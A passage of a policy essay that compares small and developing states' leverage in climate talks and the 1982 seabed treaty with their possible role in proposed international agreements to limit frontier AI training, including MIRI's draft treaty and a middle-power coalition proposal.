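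The United States won a change to the same article on the final evening. The draft's wording, that developed countries "shall" take the lead, would have created a legal duty and probably required the consent of a hostile US Senate. The organisers replaced "shall" with "should" and presented this as a technical correction. The conference adopted the agreement at 7:29 pm, according to the Earth Negotiations Bulletin's *Summary report, 29 November* (2015).

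### The last day in Glasgow

The draft decision at the Glasgow conference of November 2021 called on countries to speed up the "phase-out" of unabated coal power (power from plants that do not capture their carbon). Coal then supplied 71 percent of India's electricity and 65 percent of China's, according to S&P Global (2021). On 10 November, three days before the conference ended, the United States and China issued a joint declaration in which China promised to phase *down* its coal use.

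On Saturday 13 November, India's environment minister, Bhupender Yadav, objected that the draft lacked balance and asked how anyone could expect developing countries to promise to phase out coal and fossil fuel subsidies while they still had to deal with poverty. Envoys from India, China, the United States and the European Union then met in private. In the closing session, China asked for wording closer to its declaration with the United States. According to Energy Connects' *India’s Last-Minute Coal Defense at COP26 Hid Role of China, U.S*, Yadav then read out a new version of the paragraph with "phase-down" in place of "phase-out". Several island states protested but let the text pass. The British president of the conference, Alok Sharma, apologised for the process and declared the decision adopted.

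India took most of the blame because its minister read out the change, but the two largest emitters had written the phrase earlier in the week. The Quint's *New Climate Deal Struck at COP26 After Late Pushback* reports that South Africa, Iran and Nigeria also supported India and China on coal. The "phase-out" of inefficient fossil fuel subsidies stayed in the text. Even the weaker line on coal had no precedent in the UN climate talks, according to Carbon Brief's *COP26*.

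Any island state could have objected formally. Scroll.in's *COP26* reports that Tina Stege, the climate envoy of the Marshall Islands, called the change a blow but said that parts of the package were "a lifeline for my country". The package asked governments to strengthen their 2030 targets within a year and urged rich countries to double their funding for adaptation. Blocking it over one word would have hurt the islands more than India, which could accept having no decision.

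The islands faced a similar choice at the Dubai conference in 2023. Cedric Schuster of Samoa, who chaired AOSIS, said beforehand that its members would "not sign our death certificate" by accepting a text without strong commitments to phase out fossil fuels. The AOSIS delegates had not yet entered the room when the conference president declared the adoption of a softer text on "transitioning away" from fossil fuels. They criticised the decision afterwards but did not try to undo it.

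### Influence on the text and on emissions

The islands' success in the negotiated text has not put the world on course to limit warming to 1.5°C. The UN Environment Programme (UNEP) estimates that the world emitted the equivalent of 58.4 billion tonnes of carbon dioxide in 2025, about the same as the year before. The planet has already warmed by roughly 1.4°C, according to NDTV's *World On Track For 2.6 Degrees Celsius Warming This Century*. UNEP now considers a substantial overshoot unavoidable, though warming might still return to 1.5°C later.

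| Scenario | Warming by 2100 |
|---|---|
| Policies when governments signed the Paris Agreement | About 4°C |
| Current policies | 2.8°C |
| Current national pledges in full | 2.6°C |
| Pledges and net-zero targets in full | About 2.1°C |
| UNEP's lowest-overshoot path, after a peak of 1.7–1.8°C | 1.5°C or less, with about a 50 percent chance |

The first figure comes from a report on UNEP's 2025 study in the Pakistani newspaper Dawn, and the others from the Mail & Guardian's *UN warns world will exceed 1.5°C global warming target* (2026). The lowest-overshoot path would require emissions to fall by 45 percent between 2025 and 2035, but the pledges governments have submitted would cut them by 11 to 15 percent.

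UNEP credits the Paris Agreement with a "pivotal" part in the large fall in projected warming from 4°C to 2.8°C, according to Carbon Brief's *UNEP*. It is less clear how much of this the islands can claim. Solar and wind power grew faster than even the most optimistic forecasts, partly for commercial reasons, and governments might have adopted many of the same policies under a 2°C goal. The strongest argument that the 1.5°C goal had a separate effect is that net-zero targets followed the 2018 report. Meeting those targets would lower projected warming by another half a degree, but so far most of that benefit is only promised.

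The effect of India's victory over the coal wording is just as hard to see in the emissions figures. Neither "phase-out" nor "phase-down" obliged any country to close a power station, and world coal use reached new records in the years after Glasgow. Preliminary data for 2025 show emissions falling in India and rising in China and the United States, where the increase was the largest of any country. This shows that a government's position on a text can be only loosely connected to how its power stations operate, though one year proves little about India's direction.

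### A present danger and a costly remedy

For low-lying islands, climate change is already damaging homes, reefs and fresh water. Pa Ousman Jarju of the Gambia, a low-lying country in West Africa, told King in Paris that 1.5°C was "a matter of survival". India also has much to lose from heat, floods and failed harvests, and its government can hold its position without doubting the science. The islands and India differ mainly in who would pay for emissions cuts. The islands emit so little that a strict global limit would cost them almost nothing, and nearly all the protection they need comes from cuts elsewhere. India produces roughly 8 percent of world emissions and would bear most of the cost of its own cuts, while the benefits would go to everyone. It would also face those costs now, through more expensive electricity or slower growth, but most of the protection would come decades later.

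Indian voters can see a coal plant close but not the flood that its closure helped to prevent. Abungu and colleagues expect that developing states could similarly come to see limits on AI as slowing their development.

| Group | What it could deny the others | What it needed from them |
|---|---|---|
| Small island states | Consensus, and the claim that the most endangered countries accept the deal | Deep cuts by every large emitter; money for adaptation |
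| India | Consensus, and cuts in a large and growing share of emissions | Room to emit; finance and technology |
| Saudi Arabia and other oil exporters | Consensus on any text that names fossil fuels or endorses inconvenient science | Continued demand for oil |
| European Union and United States | Finance, technology and cuts in their own emissions | Cuts by China and India; the islands' support |

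India had the stronger position because it could withhold emissions cuts as well as its agreement to a text. If the talks failed, it could keep burning coal. The islands could also refuse a text, but other countries would then keep emitting and the islands would suffer first.

Some of the islands helped to stop a deal at the November 2026 conference in Antalya. The conference's Turkish and Australian presidents proposed a pact that acknowledged the coming overshoot of 1.5°C but, after pressure from Saudi Arabia and Russia, did not mention fossil fuels. The EU, Panama, the Marshall Islands and others rejected it, according to the Mail & Guardian's *COP31 collapses without climate deal as fossil fuel and finance divisions deepen* (2026). The islands now had the support of the EU, which had taken part in the private talks over coal in Glasgow while they protested without it. A president can't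 easily overrule a bloc of 27 states as Mexico once overruled Bolivia.

The alliance with Europe also divided the islands. Chatterjee and Kung (2026) report in *'Antalya pact' at COP 31 collapses as EU brinkmanship derails decision* that some AOSIS members joined the EU in demanding a plan for leaving fossil fuels, while others sided with the large developing countries that opposed one. The details are uncertain because they relied on unnamed sources and wrote for Third World Network, which blames the EU for the collapse.

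The refusal cost the islands little money, because the presidents had already dropped a proposed target of $120 billion a year for adaptation. It also removed language that India wanted. Yadav had claimed credit for making equity and differentiated responsibilities central to the draft, according to The New Indian Express' *COP-out*. But the Paris Agreement still contains both the 1.5°C goal and the principle of differentiated responsibilities, and the parties will resume the argument over fossil fuels in Addis Ababa in November 2027.

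## The deep seabed treaty and the states that stayed outside

Developing states once wrote the binding rules for a new industry largely on their own terms. The 1982 UN Convention on the Law of the Sea put an international authority in charge of mining the ocean floor beyond national waters, and 130 governments voted for it. The United States refused to sign, and almost no industrial country ratified the convention until 1994, when its supporters agreed to rewrite the chapter on mining.

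### A technology few states had

Polymetallic nodules are dark, potato-sized lumps that cover parts of the Pacific seabed several kilometres down. They contain nickel, copper, cobalt and manganese. A British expedition found the first ones in 1873, but companies learned to lift them only in the 1970s. A handful of consortia from North America, Western Europe and Japan had the equipment, and in 1978 one raised several hundred tonnes. Other governments could only guess how close commercial mining was. In 1974 the CIA had used a supposed mining ship to raise part of a sunken Soviet submarine.

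Most states could not mine nodules themselves and feared that a few rich countries would take the best sites before anyone else could compete, much as non-frontier states now fear exclusion from AI. Exporters of copper and cobalt, such as Zambia and Zaire, also stood to lose income if seabed metals pushed prices down.

Malta's ambassador to the UN, Arvid Pardo, proposed in 1967 that the deep seabed should belong to everyone. Three years later the General Assembly declared it "the common heritage of mankind" by 108 votes to none, with 14 abstentions. The treaty conference that opened in 1973 covered the whole law of the sea, which gave the G77 something to trade. The United States and the Soviet Union wanted a guaranteed right to send warships and submarines through narrow straits. The G77 insisted on a single treaty that states had to accept whole, so that the two powers could get their navigation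 rights only by accepting its terms for the seabed.

### What the G77 obtained

The group's gains are in Part XI of the convention, which the International Seabed Authority's *Consolidation of Part XI of the Convention and the Implementation Agreement* (2025) prints alongside the later changes. No state may claim any part of the deep seabed, and no party may recognise rights to minerals taken outside the treaty's rules. The convention created the Authority, based in Jamaica, to control all deep-seabed mining on behalf of humanity. The Authority must share the proceeds fairly, with particular regard for developing states.

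The Authority would also have its own mining company, the Enterprise. A private company applying for a site had to propose an area large enough for two mines, and the Authority would reserve half of it for the Enterprise or for developing states. Member states would finance the Enterprise's first mine through interest-free loans and guarantees. Private miners had to sell their technology on fair commercial terms to the Enterprise, and to developing states that wanted to mine a reserved site, if those buyers could not get the equipment elsewhere.

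Production limits protected countries that mined the same metals on land. For an interim period of up to 25 years, seabed mines could together produce no more nickel than a formula allowed:

ceiling = growth in nickel demand over the five years before mining began + 60 percent of the growth since then

Suppose demand grows by a steady 25,000 tonnes a year. In the first year of mining, the ceiling would be 125,000 plus 15,000, or 140,000 tonnes. The treaty reserved 38,000 tonnes for the Enterprise and capped any single operation at 46,500, so there would be room for two full-sized private mines. By the tenth year the ceiling would be 275,000 tonnes, leaving room for five.

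Each member of the Authority's Assembly has one vote, and a two-thirds majority can decide matters of substance. A Council of 36 members takes most decisions about mining. Under the 1982 text, the Council needed two-thirds or three-quarters of the votes, depending on the subject, and consensus to adopt mining regulations. The text guaranteed one seat to the largest consumer of seabed metals, then the United States, and three to the Soviet bloc. After 15 years of commercial mining, a conference would review the whole system. If the conference could not agree within five years, three-quarters of the parties could change the rules for all of them.

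### The 1982 vote and the separate arrangements

President Jimmy Carter's negotiators had accepted most of this by 1980. Ronald Reagan, who took office the following January, ordered a review and then asked for major changes. He wanted no compulsory technology transfer, more American influence in the Authority and no amendments without American consent. The conference guaranteed sites to companies that had already invested but did not change the main provisions.

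The United States demanded a vote on the convention and voted against it. On 30 April 1982 the conference adopted the convention by 130 votes to 4, with 17 abstentions. Israel, Turkey and Venezuela also voted against it, for reasons unrelated to mining. The United Kingdom, West Germany, Italy, the Netherlands and most of the Soviet bloc abstained.

The G77's issue linkage then failed because the United States took the parts of the package it wanted without accepting Part XI. In 1983 Reagan announced that the country would treat the convention's navigation rules as customary law, which binds states whether or not they join the treaty, and claimed a 200-mile economic zone.

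The industrial states also arranged an alternative to the Authority. In 1980 the US Congress passed the Deep Seabed Hard Mineral Resources Act, which let the government license American companies to mine in international waters. The Legal 500's *Analyzing The Legal Landscape Since Trump’s 2025 Deep Sea Mining Executive Order* (2026) describes the act as an interim framework while the treaty talks went on. West Germany, Britain, France and Japan passed similar laws. Four of these states agreed in 1982 to keep their companies off one another's sites, and eight industrial states agreed to do the same in 1984.

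None of those companies ever mined commercially. Metal prices were low, and investors had little reason to spend hundreds of millions of dollars on a site when most governments disputed the owner's right to it. The industrial states' alternative to the treaty therefore let them refuse to join, but it did not enable them to produce any metal.

### The 1994 agreement

By late 1993, sixty states had ratified the convention, enough to bring it into force a year later. Nearly all were developing countries. The convention was about to bind mainly governments that could not mine the deep seabed, much as the later ban on nuclear weapons bound governments that did not have them. These governments would also have had to pay for the Authority without contributions from the rich states.

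UN-led talks began in 1990, and in July 1994 the General Assembly adopted a new agreement by 121 votes to none, with 7 abstentions. Officially the agreement implements Part XI, but it prevails wherever the two conflict.

| Subject | 1982 convention | 1994 agreement |
|---|---|---|
| Ownership | Common heritage; no national claims | Unchanged |
| The Enterprise | Member states finance its first mine | No duty to finance it; it starts with joint ventures |
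| Technology | Miners must sell it to the Enterprise and some developing states | Buyers use the open market or joint ventures; governments promise to cooperate |
| Production | Ceiling tied to nickel demand | No ceiling; commercial principles and limits on subsidies |
| Council votes | Two-thirds or three-quarters; consensus on mining regulations | Two-thirds, unless most members of one interest group object; consensus on mining regulations |
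| American seat | For the largest consumer | For the largest economy in 1994, if it joins |
| Changing the system | Three-quarters of the parties could bind the rest | Only on the Council's recommendation |

The new voting rule gives small groups of rich states a veto. The main importers of the metals and the main investors in seabed mining have four Council seats each, so three importers or three investors can block a decision that every other member supports. The Council's developing states form a group with the same power.

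The majority kept the common heritage principle, the Authority's exclusive control, the reserved sites and the duty to share proceeds. But it gave up nearly every clause that would have moved money or technology to poorer countries by a fixed date.

In exchange, the treaty gained most of the missing members. Germany, Japan, France, Britain, Russia and China had all joined by 1997, and the Authority now has about 170 members. But the United States has never ratified the agreement, even though it largely met American objections. President Bill Clinton signed it and sent it to the Senate, where a treaty needs two-thirds of the votes, but the full Senate has never voted on it. When the Authority's Assembly elected Italy to the Council in July 2026, Italy promised to give up its seat if the United States joins, according to the Earth Negotiations Bulletin's *Summary report, 13–31 July 2026* (2026).

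### Nauru and the two-year rule

Under the 1994 agreement, the Council must also finish writing mining regulations within two years if a state whose company intends to mine asks for them. If it misses that deadline and an application is pending, the Council "shall none the less consider and provisionally approve" the mine. Without this clause, opponents could prevent mining by never completing the rules.

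Nauru, a Pacific island country of about 12,000 people that now calls itself Naoero, was the first state to use it, making its request in June 2021. Nauru sponsors Nauru Ocean Resources Inc. (NORI), a subsidiary of the Canadian firm The Metals Company. NORI has held an exploration contract from the Authority since 2011, TerraDaily reports. The rule, which had reassured industrial states, let Nauru put pressure on the entire membership.

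The Council missed its July 2023 deadline. It declared that nobody should mine commercially without regulations and set a new target of 2025, which it also missed. Lawyers still disagree about whether "consider and provisionally approve" would let the Council reject an application. If the Authority's technical commission recommended a mine, the Council could reject it only by a two-thirds vote that included a majority of every interest group, so two of the four investor states could block a rejection. No company has tested this, because The Metals Company sought approval from the US government instead.

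### The coalition for a pause

Scientists know little about life on the deep seabed or how far mining would damage it. By the end of July 2026, 46 states had called for a moratorium or precautionary pause until more is known. Palau, Fiji and Samoa helped start the campaign in 2022, and France, Germany and Chile support it. The latest to join were Mauritius, Mozambique and the Congo, according to WWF, an environmental group quoted in blue News' *Deep-sea mining* (2026).

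Some supporters also have commercial reasons. Chile, for example, exports more copper than any other country and would gain little from a new source. Shared proceeds have also become a weaker argument for mining. One delegate told the Earth Negotiations Bulletin that the Authority might earn "little money" from mining but would have to compensate developing countries whose own mines lost business.

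The 46 states are far short of the two-thirds they would need to impose a moratorium through the Assembly. They don't need one while the rules are unfinished, because the Council must adopt mining regulations by consensus and any of its 36 members can object. So far they have mostly not had to object, because governments still disagree about environmental limits, monopolies and who would pay for damage. Researchers at the German institute RIFS who follow the talks expect them to continue into 2027 (*How to Govern the Deep Ocean?*, 2026).

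Small states disagree about seabed mining. Nauru and Tonga sponsor mining companies and want the rules finished. Vanuatu asked the Assembly in July to examine whether the science is good enough to base decisions on, but members could not agree on an outcome. The African Group takes a middle position and wants standards for inspection and monitoring in place before anyone applies to mine.

### The American licences

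In April 2025 President Donald Trump ordered his officials to speed up seabed mining permits under the 1980 act, partly to reduce American dependence on rival countries for critical metals. Investing News Network's *NOAA Approves TMC's Second Deep-Sea Mining License* (2026) explains that the government's legal position is that mining is one of the freedoms of the high seas. In January 2026 the National Oceanic and Atmospheric Administration (NOAA), which handles the permits, began letting companies apply for exploration and mining rights together. The Metals Company's American subsidiary applied the next day for rights to 65,000 square kilometres of the Pacific.

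Part of that area overlaps sites that the company's subsidiaries in Nauru and Tonga explore under contracts with the Authority. American applications also cover about 80,000 square kilometres of seabed that the Authority has reserved for the Enterprise and developing states. These reserved sites are among the few material assets the majority kept in 1994.

The United States had not approved any mining by late November 2026. NOAA expected to decide by mid-December whether to certify The Metals Company's application for both exploration and mining, according to Marine Technology News' *The Metals Company Hopes for US Seabed Mining Permit Decision Next Month* (2026). An environmental review would follow. The company had hoped to finish the process by early 2027, but an NOAA official has since promised only a first mining permit within twelve months, according to Van Dyke's *NOAA Commits to First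 Deep-Sea Mining Certification Within Two Months*, published on a blog that supports the industry. Conservation groups have sued over an earlier certification that covers only exploration.

The Authority has responded weakly. In January 2026 its secretary-general asked 21 contractors whether any of their activities might breach their obligations. All said no, and the subsidiaries in Nauru and Tonga took the Authority to an international tribunal to stop the inquiry. In July the tribunal told the Authority to explain its procedures to the subsidiaries and both sides not to make the dispute worse. The Council extended NORI's exploration contract that month because the company had met the formal criteria. Greenpeace objected that data NORI had gathered under that contract had supported its parent company's American application.

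The Assembly also considered asking the tribunal for an opinion on mining outside the treaty. Members agreed that the situation was grave but could not agree on the request. They could in principle have voted on it, but chose to continue discussions under Malta's guidance.

### Overreach or lasting constraint

The argument that the G77 overreached in 1982 rests on what happened over the next twelve years. Without the industrial states, the treaty had no Authority, no revenue and no technology to transfer, and the majority had to give up its most ambitious clauses to get them to join. The Enterprise still has only an interim director-general, more than forty years after governments voted to create it. Germany, Britain and Japan might have joined a more modest treaty a decade earlier.

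The United States probably would not have joined even if the G77 had made fewer late demands. Carter's government had been close to accepting Part XI, and Reagan's election changed the American position more than any of those demands did. To bring the United States in, developing states conceded nearly everything Reagan had asked for in 1994, but the Senate still did not act, and the country has never joined.

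The other reading is that the majority secured an institution that has kept control of the seabed. Companies from China, Germany, Japan and elsewhere sought contracts from the Authority, and so did The Metals Company for more than a decade. Nobody has yet mined commercially. The treaty is only partly responsible for that, since for most of the period seabed metals were too expensive to compete with metals from land. But a miner needs buyers and investors to accept its right to the metal, and the treaty forbids some 170 governments to recognise that right if the miner bypasses the Authority.

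The second reading is more convincing for the rule on ownership, and the first for the promises of money and technology. Accepting common ownership cost the industrial states little while mining was unprofitable, but compulsory transfers would have cost their companies something from the start. A majority of states has less leverage over AI, because a company does not need other countries to recognise its title to a site before it trains a model.

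Even the rule on ownership now faces its first serious test. PJ Media's *Trump Put Seabed Mining on the Fast Track* (2026) reports that The Metals Company is considering overseas plants to process its nodules, and that the most suitable ones are in countries that belong to the Authority. One of these countries is Japan, where the company has already tried out smelting. But Japan has also been strengthening its cooperation with the United States on critical minerals, according to A&O Shearman's *Deep Sea Mining In 2026* (2026). If the United States issues a permit, Japan and other members will have to either refuse the metal or accept that a state outside the treaty can sell what belongs to everyone under the treaty.

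## Proposed agreements on frontier AI

No treaty yet limits the training of frontier AI systems, so no coalition has had the chance to block one. Researchers have drafted possible agreements, which differ sharply in the role they leave to states other than the United States and China. How much those states could demand depends partly on whether technology lets anyone train or adapt a dangerous system on their territory, because the frontier states can ignore a government only where this is impossible.

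### Data centres, human feedback and open models

Abungu and colleagues argued in 2023 that somebody could train frontier AI models at least in countries such as India and Singapore. India had by then deployed 18 supercomputers, the fastest ranked 75th in the world. Amazon and Microsoft had each announced plans for more than a gigawatt of data centres there over ten years. Foreign companies could also train models in rented data centres far from home, because training doesn't require constant exchanges with users, as running an application does. Governments eager for investment would offer these companies land and tax breaks.

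The data centre size needed to train the most capable models has grown since then. Abungu and colleagues took 10 megawatts as the minimum, and cited an estimate that between 325 and 1,400 data centres in the world were that large. The Nvidia H100 chip, now the usual unit for measuring AI computing, draws 700 watts according to *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025), a draft treaty from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) in California. Ten megawatts would power about 14,000 H100s if none of it went to cooling, while the largest AI data centres hold hundreds of thousands of chips. A 10-megawatt centre is therefore no longer enough to train a frontier model, but 14,000 H100s could still exceed the training limit in MIRI's draft within a day or two.

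The argument about human feedback has held up least well over time. Developers improve a model's behaviour by having people compare its answers and training it to prefer the ones people chose. Much of this work went to Kenya, Uganda and India, and Kenyan workers earned about $13 to $16 a day. Abungu and colleagues suggested that governments raise minimum wages and taxes for this work, which would make highly capable AI more expensive to build.

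It would hardly have done so even then. Doubling the pay of 1,000 workers who earn $15 a day for 250 days a year would cost an extra $3.75 million a year. In 2023 Amazon alone promised up to $4 billion to the AI company Anthropic, about a thousand times as much. Companies could also have moved the work elsewhere or done less of it. Doing less might have made models more dangerous, because the method makes them less harmful. Developers now rely more on feedback from other AI systems and on problems whose answers a program can check. Abungu and colleagues foresaw AI feedback but expected people to keep a major role.

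Their claim about open models has become stronger. In 2023 their main examples were chatbots such as Vicuna, a smaller Meta model that its developers trained on 70,000 ChatGPT conversations. Another AI model rated Vicuna's answers at 92 percent of ChatGPT's quality, but closer tests found that such imitations had copied ChatGPT's style more than its knowledge. By 2025 anyone could download models that Scher and colleagues describe as near the frontier, such as DeepSeek-R1 from China and gpt-oss-120B from the American company OpenAI. A programmer in Bengaluru or Lagos can now start from a strong model instead of imitating one.

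Open models make it more necessary for many governments to cooperate, but they also weaken what each government can offer in return. Indonesia could promise virus samples because its own laboratories held them, whereas no government can reliably promise that none of its programmers will alter a model already on their computers. Acting alone, the frontier states could forbid their companies to release new open models, though they could not recall those already released.

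### From development to weaker rules

Abungu and colleagues also argue that developing states have shaped many international institutions. Besides the climate talks and the Doha declaration on medicines, they cite the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, which they say the Non-Aligned Movement "significantly democratized" by pressing for fairer reviews. They also credit the G77 with securing decisions by consensus at UNCTAD, the UN's trade and development body.

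These examples show influence over procedure more clearly than influence over powerful states. Scher and colleagues point out that governments have never amended the non-proliferation treaty, and it still lets five countries keep nuclear weapons while forbidding them to the rest. UNCTAD worked by consensus, but the rich countries negotiated their binding tariff cuts in the GATT. South Africa gained authority in nuclear diplomacy by dismantling its bombs, but no non-frontier state has a comparable AI system to give up. The examples also omit the deep seabed treaty, in which the majority wrote the rules and then gave up most of the clauses on money and technology.

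Their argument about development is more useful for predicting what these states would do to an AI agreement. It starts with the growth forecasts that governments hear. A 2018 report by the consultancy Access Partnership and the University of Pretoria cited a projection that AI might double economic growth in countries such as the United States and China by 2035, and said that even a fraction of that would greatly reduce poverty in Africa. Governments respond with national strategies, AI agencies and partnerships with companies. Once they regard AI as a source of growth comparable to labour or capital, they see any rule that slows it as an obstacle to development. They might then support weaker international rules and relax their own data and labour laws to attract developers, which would make it easier for someone to build and release a dangerous system.

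A government can want AI without wanting weak rules for the most advanced systems. It could demand both cheap access to existing AI and strict limits on new systems. A clinic in Nairobi, for example, could keep using today's models if governments banned the training of much larger ones. MIRI's draft agreement would permit this use, and it allows exemptions for applications such as medical technology and self-driving cars.

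A developing state might still refuse the limits because it may expect the next generation of models to work well in its own languages or be cheap enough for its schools. A limit on new training also favours those who have already trained their models. India has a national strategy to become a global leader in AI by 2030, but under MIRI's draft its companies could not train models as large as those that American and Chinese companies already had and could keep running. India has long objected to similar terms in the climate talks.

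In the UN talks on AI, the G77 put development first but did not contest the safety language. In the pandemic talks, developing states did weaken the rules on prevention, which would have required them to pay for new surveillance. They may therefore resist an AI agreement less because of its purpose than because of the costs it puts on them.

### A treaty run by the United States and China

MIRI's draft agreement would stop anyone from building *artificial superintelligence*, which it defines as AI capable enough to plan and carry out the destruction of humanity. Nobody knows how much computing power this would take, so Scher and colleagues set the limits low. Training runs that use more than 10²⁴ calculations in total would be illegal, those between 10²² and 10²⁴ would need permission, and smaller ones would be unrestricted. Any cluster with more computing power than 16 H100 chips would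 have to be in a monitored facility. Scher and colleagues expect the halt to last as long as the danger does, possibly for decades, and acknowledge that the political will for it does not exist.

The United States and China would initially be the only members of the treaty's Executive Council, which would decide by consensus, so either could veto any proposal from the treaty's technical body. Inspectors from both countries would have to be on site and give written approval for any training that needs permission. An Indian university would therefore need American and Chinese consent to train a medium-sized model, while India would have no such power over training in the United States or China.

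Inspections would be just as unequal. Any party could request a search of a suspicious site, but both Council members, the United States and China, would have to agree, so each could block a search on its own territory. Any other party would have to admit inspectors within 24 hours, though it could object to particular people on the team and would face at most 20 such searches a year. Under MIRI's draft, the other parties could not block a decision even by acting together, whereas seven elected members of the UN Security Council can block one by withholding their votes.

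Other parties to MIRI's draft treaty could not stop the Council's two members from changing it. They could recommend amendments, but the Council could ignore them, and its own amendments would take effect as soon as both members agreed. In 1982 the United States objected to a seabed treaty that a large majority could amend without its consent. Under MIRI's draft, two countries could amend the treaty without the consent of almost every other country. A state that disliked an amendment could leave after a year's notice, but only after giving up its large chip clusters and its equipment for making advanced chips.

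Non-frontier states would therefore have to bargain before they joined. A seat on the Council would be the most valuable concession, because each new member would get a veto. Scher and colleagues expect that states with "specific leverage over AI development" might be admitted, but they want to keep the Council small so that it can change the rules quickly. Other states could ask for money or access to computing instead. The draft already exempts them from paying for the treaty's regular budget, which only Council members would fund.

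Taiwan makes most of the world's AI chips, but China would not accept it as a party to an agreement. Scher and colleagues suggest copying the arrangement used for nuclear safeguards. Taiwan is outside the non-proliferation treaty but says it is bound by the treaty's principles, and it admits inspectors under an agreement with the United States and the International Atomic Energy Agency. A similar arrangement for AI would secure Taiwan's compliance without giving it a vote.

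### A coalition that starts without them

Conjecture, an AI company in London, and ControlAI, a group that campaigns on AI risk, have proposed that middle powers first agree among themselves to prevent superintelligence, then press the United States and China to join. Members would restrict exports of AI hardware and software to outsiders and stop buying AI services from them. If a country continued dangerous research, penalties would grow from targeted sanctions to a full economic boycott. In extreme cases, members could claim a right of self-defence before any attack had occurred. They would agree in advance which acts trigger which penalties, so that they all respond together and share the burden of any retaliation.

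The agreement would take effect once its members had at least 20 percent of the world's economic output and 20 percent of its population. No single state could block it, but the population requirement gives developing countries a collective veto. The European Union, Japan, the United Kingdom, Canada, South Korea and Australia together produce well over a fifth of world output but have only about 9 percent of the world's people. To meet the population requirement, they would need India to join, or several countries the size of Indonesia, Nigeria, Pakistan and Brazil.

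| Stage | Who could block under MIRI's draft | Who could block under the middle-power proposal |
|---|---|---|
| Bringing the agreement into force | The United States or China, by staying out | No single state; enough rich or populous countries together |
| Setting the limits | The United States or China | States whose membership the others need, by making it conditional |
| Searching a suspicious site | The United States or China, even when the site is their own | Any country that has not joined, by refusing entry |
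| Punishing a breach | The United States or China can stop joint sanctions, but not measures that a party takes alone | Any member can weaken the penalties by continuing to trade |

The proposal gives no superpower a veto, but the member countries it depends on would lose American and Chinese AI services at the outset, before they had persuaded either government to change anything. Poorer members have few substitutes for these services, and the G77 has been asking for more foreign technology. Such a coalition would probably have to promise them computing power and usable models from its richer members, and the EU and Japan would have to pay for both.

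The coalition's supporters expect each new member to make the next more likely to join, since trade inside the coalition would grow while outsiders lost markets. The United States might even join to isolate China, or China to isolate the United States. But the same rivalry gives both governments a reason to offer members deals to leave. After Cancún, the United States won over several G22 members by offering them trade agreements. A country that resumed buying American AI while its neighbours kept up their boycott could expect very good terms.

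### How much the others could withhold

According to the UN panel, the United States and China together have about 90 percent of the computing power of the world's largest AI supercomputers. If danger were proportional to computing power, an agreement between the two would address about 90 percent of it. All other states combined would have leverage over only the remaining 10 percent, and most of them have none of these supercomputers.

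Scher and colleagues reject that measure for a strict ban because the number of unmonitored chips matters, not their share of the total. The table uses their figures for how long a cluster would need to reach the limit of 10²⁴ calculations. It assumes every chip costs the same as in their example, about $500,000 for 16 in 2025, and runs at full speed. Real clusters might take twice as long.

| H100 chips | Cost of the chips | Time to reach the limit |
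|---|---|---|
| 16 | $0.5 million | 2 years |
| 100 | $3 million | 117 days |
| 1,000 | $31 million | 12 days |
| 10,000 | $310 million | 28 hours |

Almost any government could afford the chips in the third row of the table if someone would sell them. Breaking the limit would not by itself cause a catastrophe, since companies had already released models that used four or five times as much computing without causing one. But better methods have been cutting the computing needed for a given level of ability by a factor of three each year. After three years at that rate, 1,000 chips could do what once took 27,000. A country that is harmless today might therefore become dangerous unless the agreement also stopped research that makes training more efficient.

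Scher and colleagues offer another way to measure leverage, by how long other developers would take to catch up. They think the nearest Chinese company would catch up in about six months if the United States stopped alone. If the United States and China both stopped but let others continue, the next closest developer would probably catch up in a couple of years. On these estimates, the two frontier states would hardly need anyone else for a two-year pause, but they would need other states' cooperation for roughly the last eighteen years of a twenty-year pause.

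The leverage of non-frontier states could therefore range from about a tenth to about nine-tenths of an agreement's value, depending mainly on how long the limits have to last. The higher figure is less certain because nobody knows how much further a country that reached today's frontier would have to go to build superintelligence. That figure also applies only to countries that could plausibly reach the frontier next, such as France, South Korea or India. A small island state could join their coalition, but its refusal would not shorten the pause.

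### Chips, hosts and migrating researchers

The countries that supply the chip industry can raise their leverage most directly. Taiwan manufactures the chips, the Dutch company ASML makes machines that print their circuits, and South Korean companies make much of their memory. The United States can't quickly replace any of these. All three countries are rich, however, so developing states would benefit from this leverage only if they formed a coalition with the suppliers.

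An embargo would also take time to work, because it would cut off new chips but leave the frontier states with the millions they already have. An embargo on both the United States and China might narrow the American lead, because American companies buy the most advanced chips while US export controls have already restricted China's supply. The US government would resist an embargo for that reason alone. Smuggling would also weaken it. Scher and colleagues estimate that smugglers have already brought between 100,000 and a million H100s into China.

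Countries that host data centres have less leverage. A government can fine the operator, cut off the electricity or send inspectors, and Abungu and colleagues recommend that hosts require reports of large training runs and make random visits. Such rules would strengthen an international agreement. But the companies that own the largest foreign centres are mostly American, and Abungu and colleagues accept that American regulation is probably the main way to control them. If a host made unwelcome demands, the next shipment of chips could go to a neighbouring country instead.

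Countries outside the agreement would gain leverage if companies moved their training there. If a third of the frontier states' computing power moved, the share outside the agreement would rise from 10 to 40 percent. An American company could not easily move its training if the United States had signed, because it would still be subject to American law. The move is more likely if the agreement permits foreign subsidiaries to do what their parent companies may not, or if researchers leave and start again elsewhere.

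AI developers who moved to a country outside the agreement would not need to bring many people. Scher and colleagues estimate that the top AI companies have around 5,000 researchers, and quote the head of an Amazon research lab who would trust fewer than 150 people with a very large computing budget. A wealthy country could hire a team of that size. Few poor countries could, and most would also lack the chips and electricity.

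MIRI's draft agreement denies AI chips to countries that stay out, and it lets any party respond to an attempt at superintelligence with sanctions, sabotage or, as a last resort, military strikes. These measures would leave a non-member much worse off, so a country's threat to stay out becomes less credible. The more dangerous a country could become outside the agreement, the more the frontier states would offer for its signature, but the more force they might also use to get it. A country that hosts a few large data centres and has no powerful ally should expect smaller offers and more pressure.

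The frontier states might also need to keep important AI infrastructure somewhere neither of them controls. Scher and colleagues mention, but do not include in their draft, the option of placing it in third countries, where others could seize or destroy it if a party withdrew. The hosts would then guarantee that both sides kept their promises. This would give a few non-frontier states more power than any vote in the UN, but both the United States and China would have to trust them with the infrastructure.

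### Leicht's objection and the replies

In *How AI Safety Is Getting Middle Powers Wrong*, Leicht argues that middle powers cannot steer frontier development and should stop trying. He thinks the EU's AI Act will fail whenever it becomes a real burden, because American developers can ask their government to intervene. Foreign regulation of technology companies worked best when few politicians were paying attention, as with the EU's data protection law, but many now follow AI closely. He also doubts that a campaign for "red lines" at the UN would succeed, because he sees no way the US government would let other countries decide what it does on AI.

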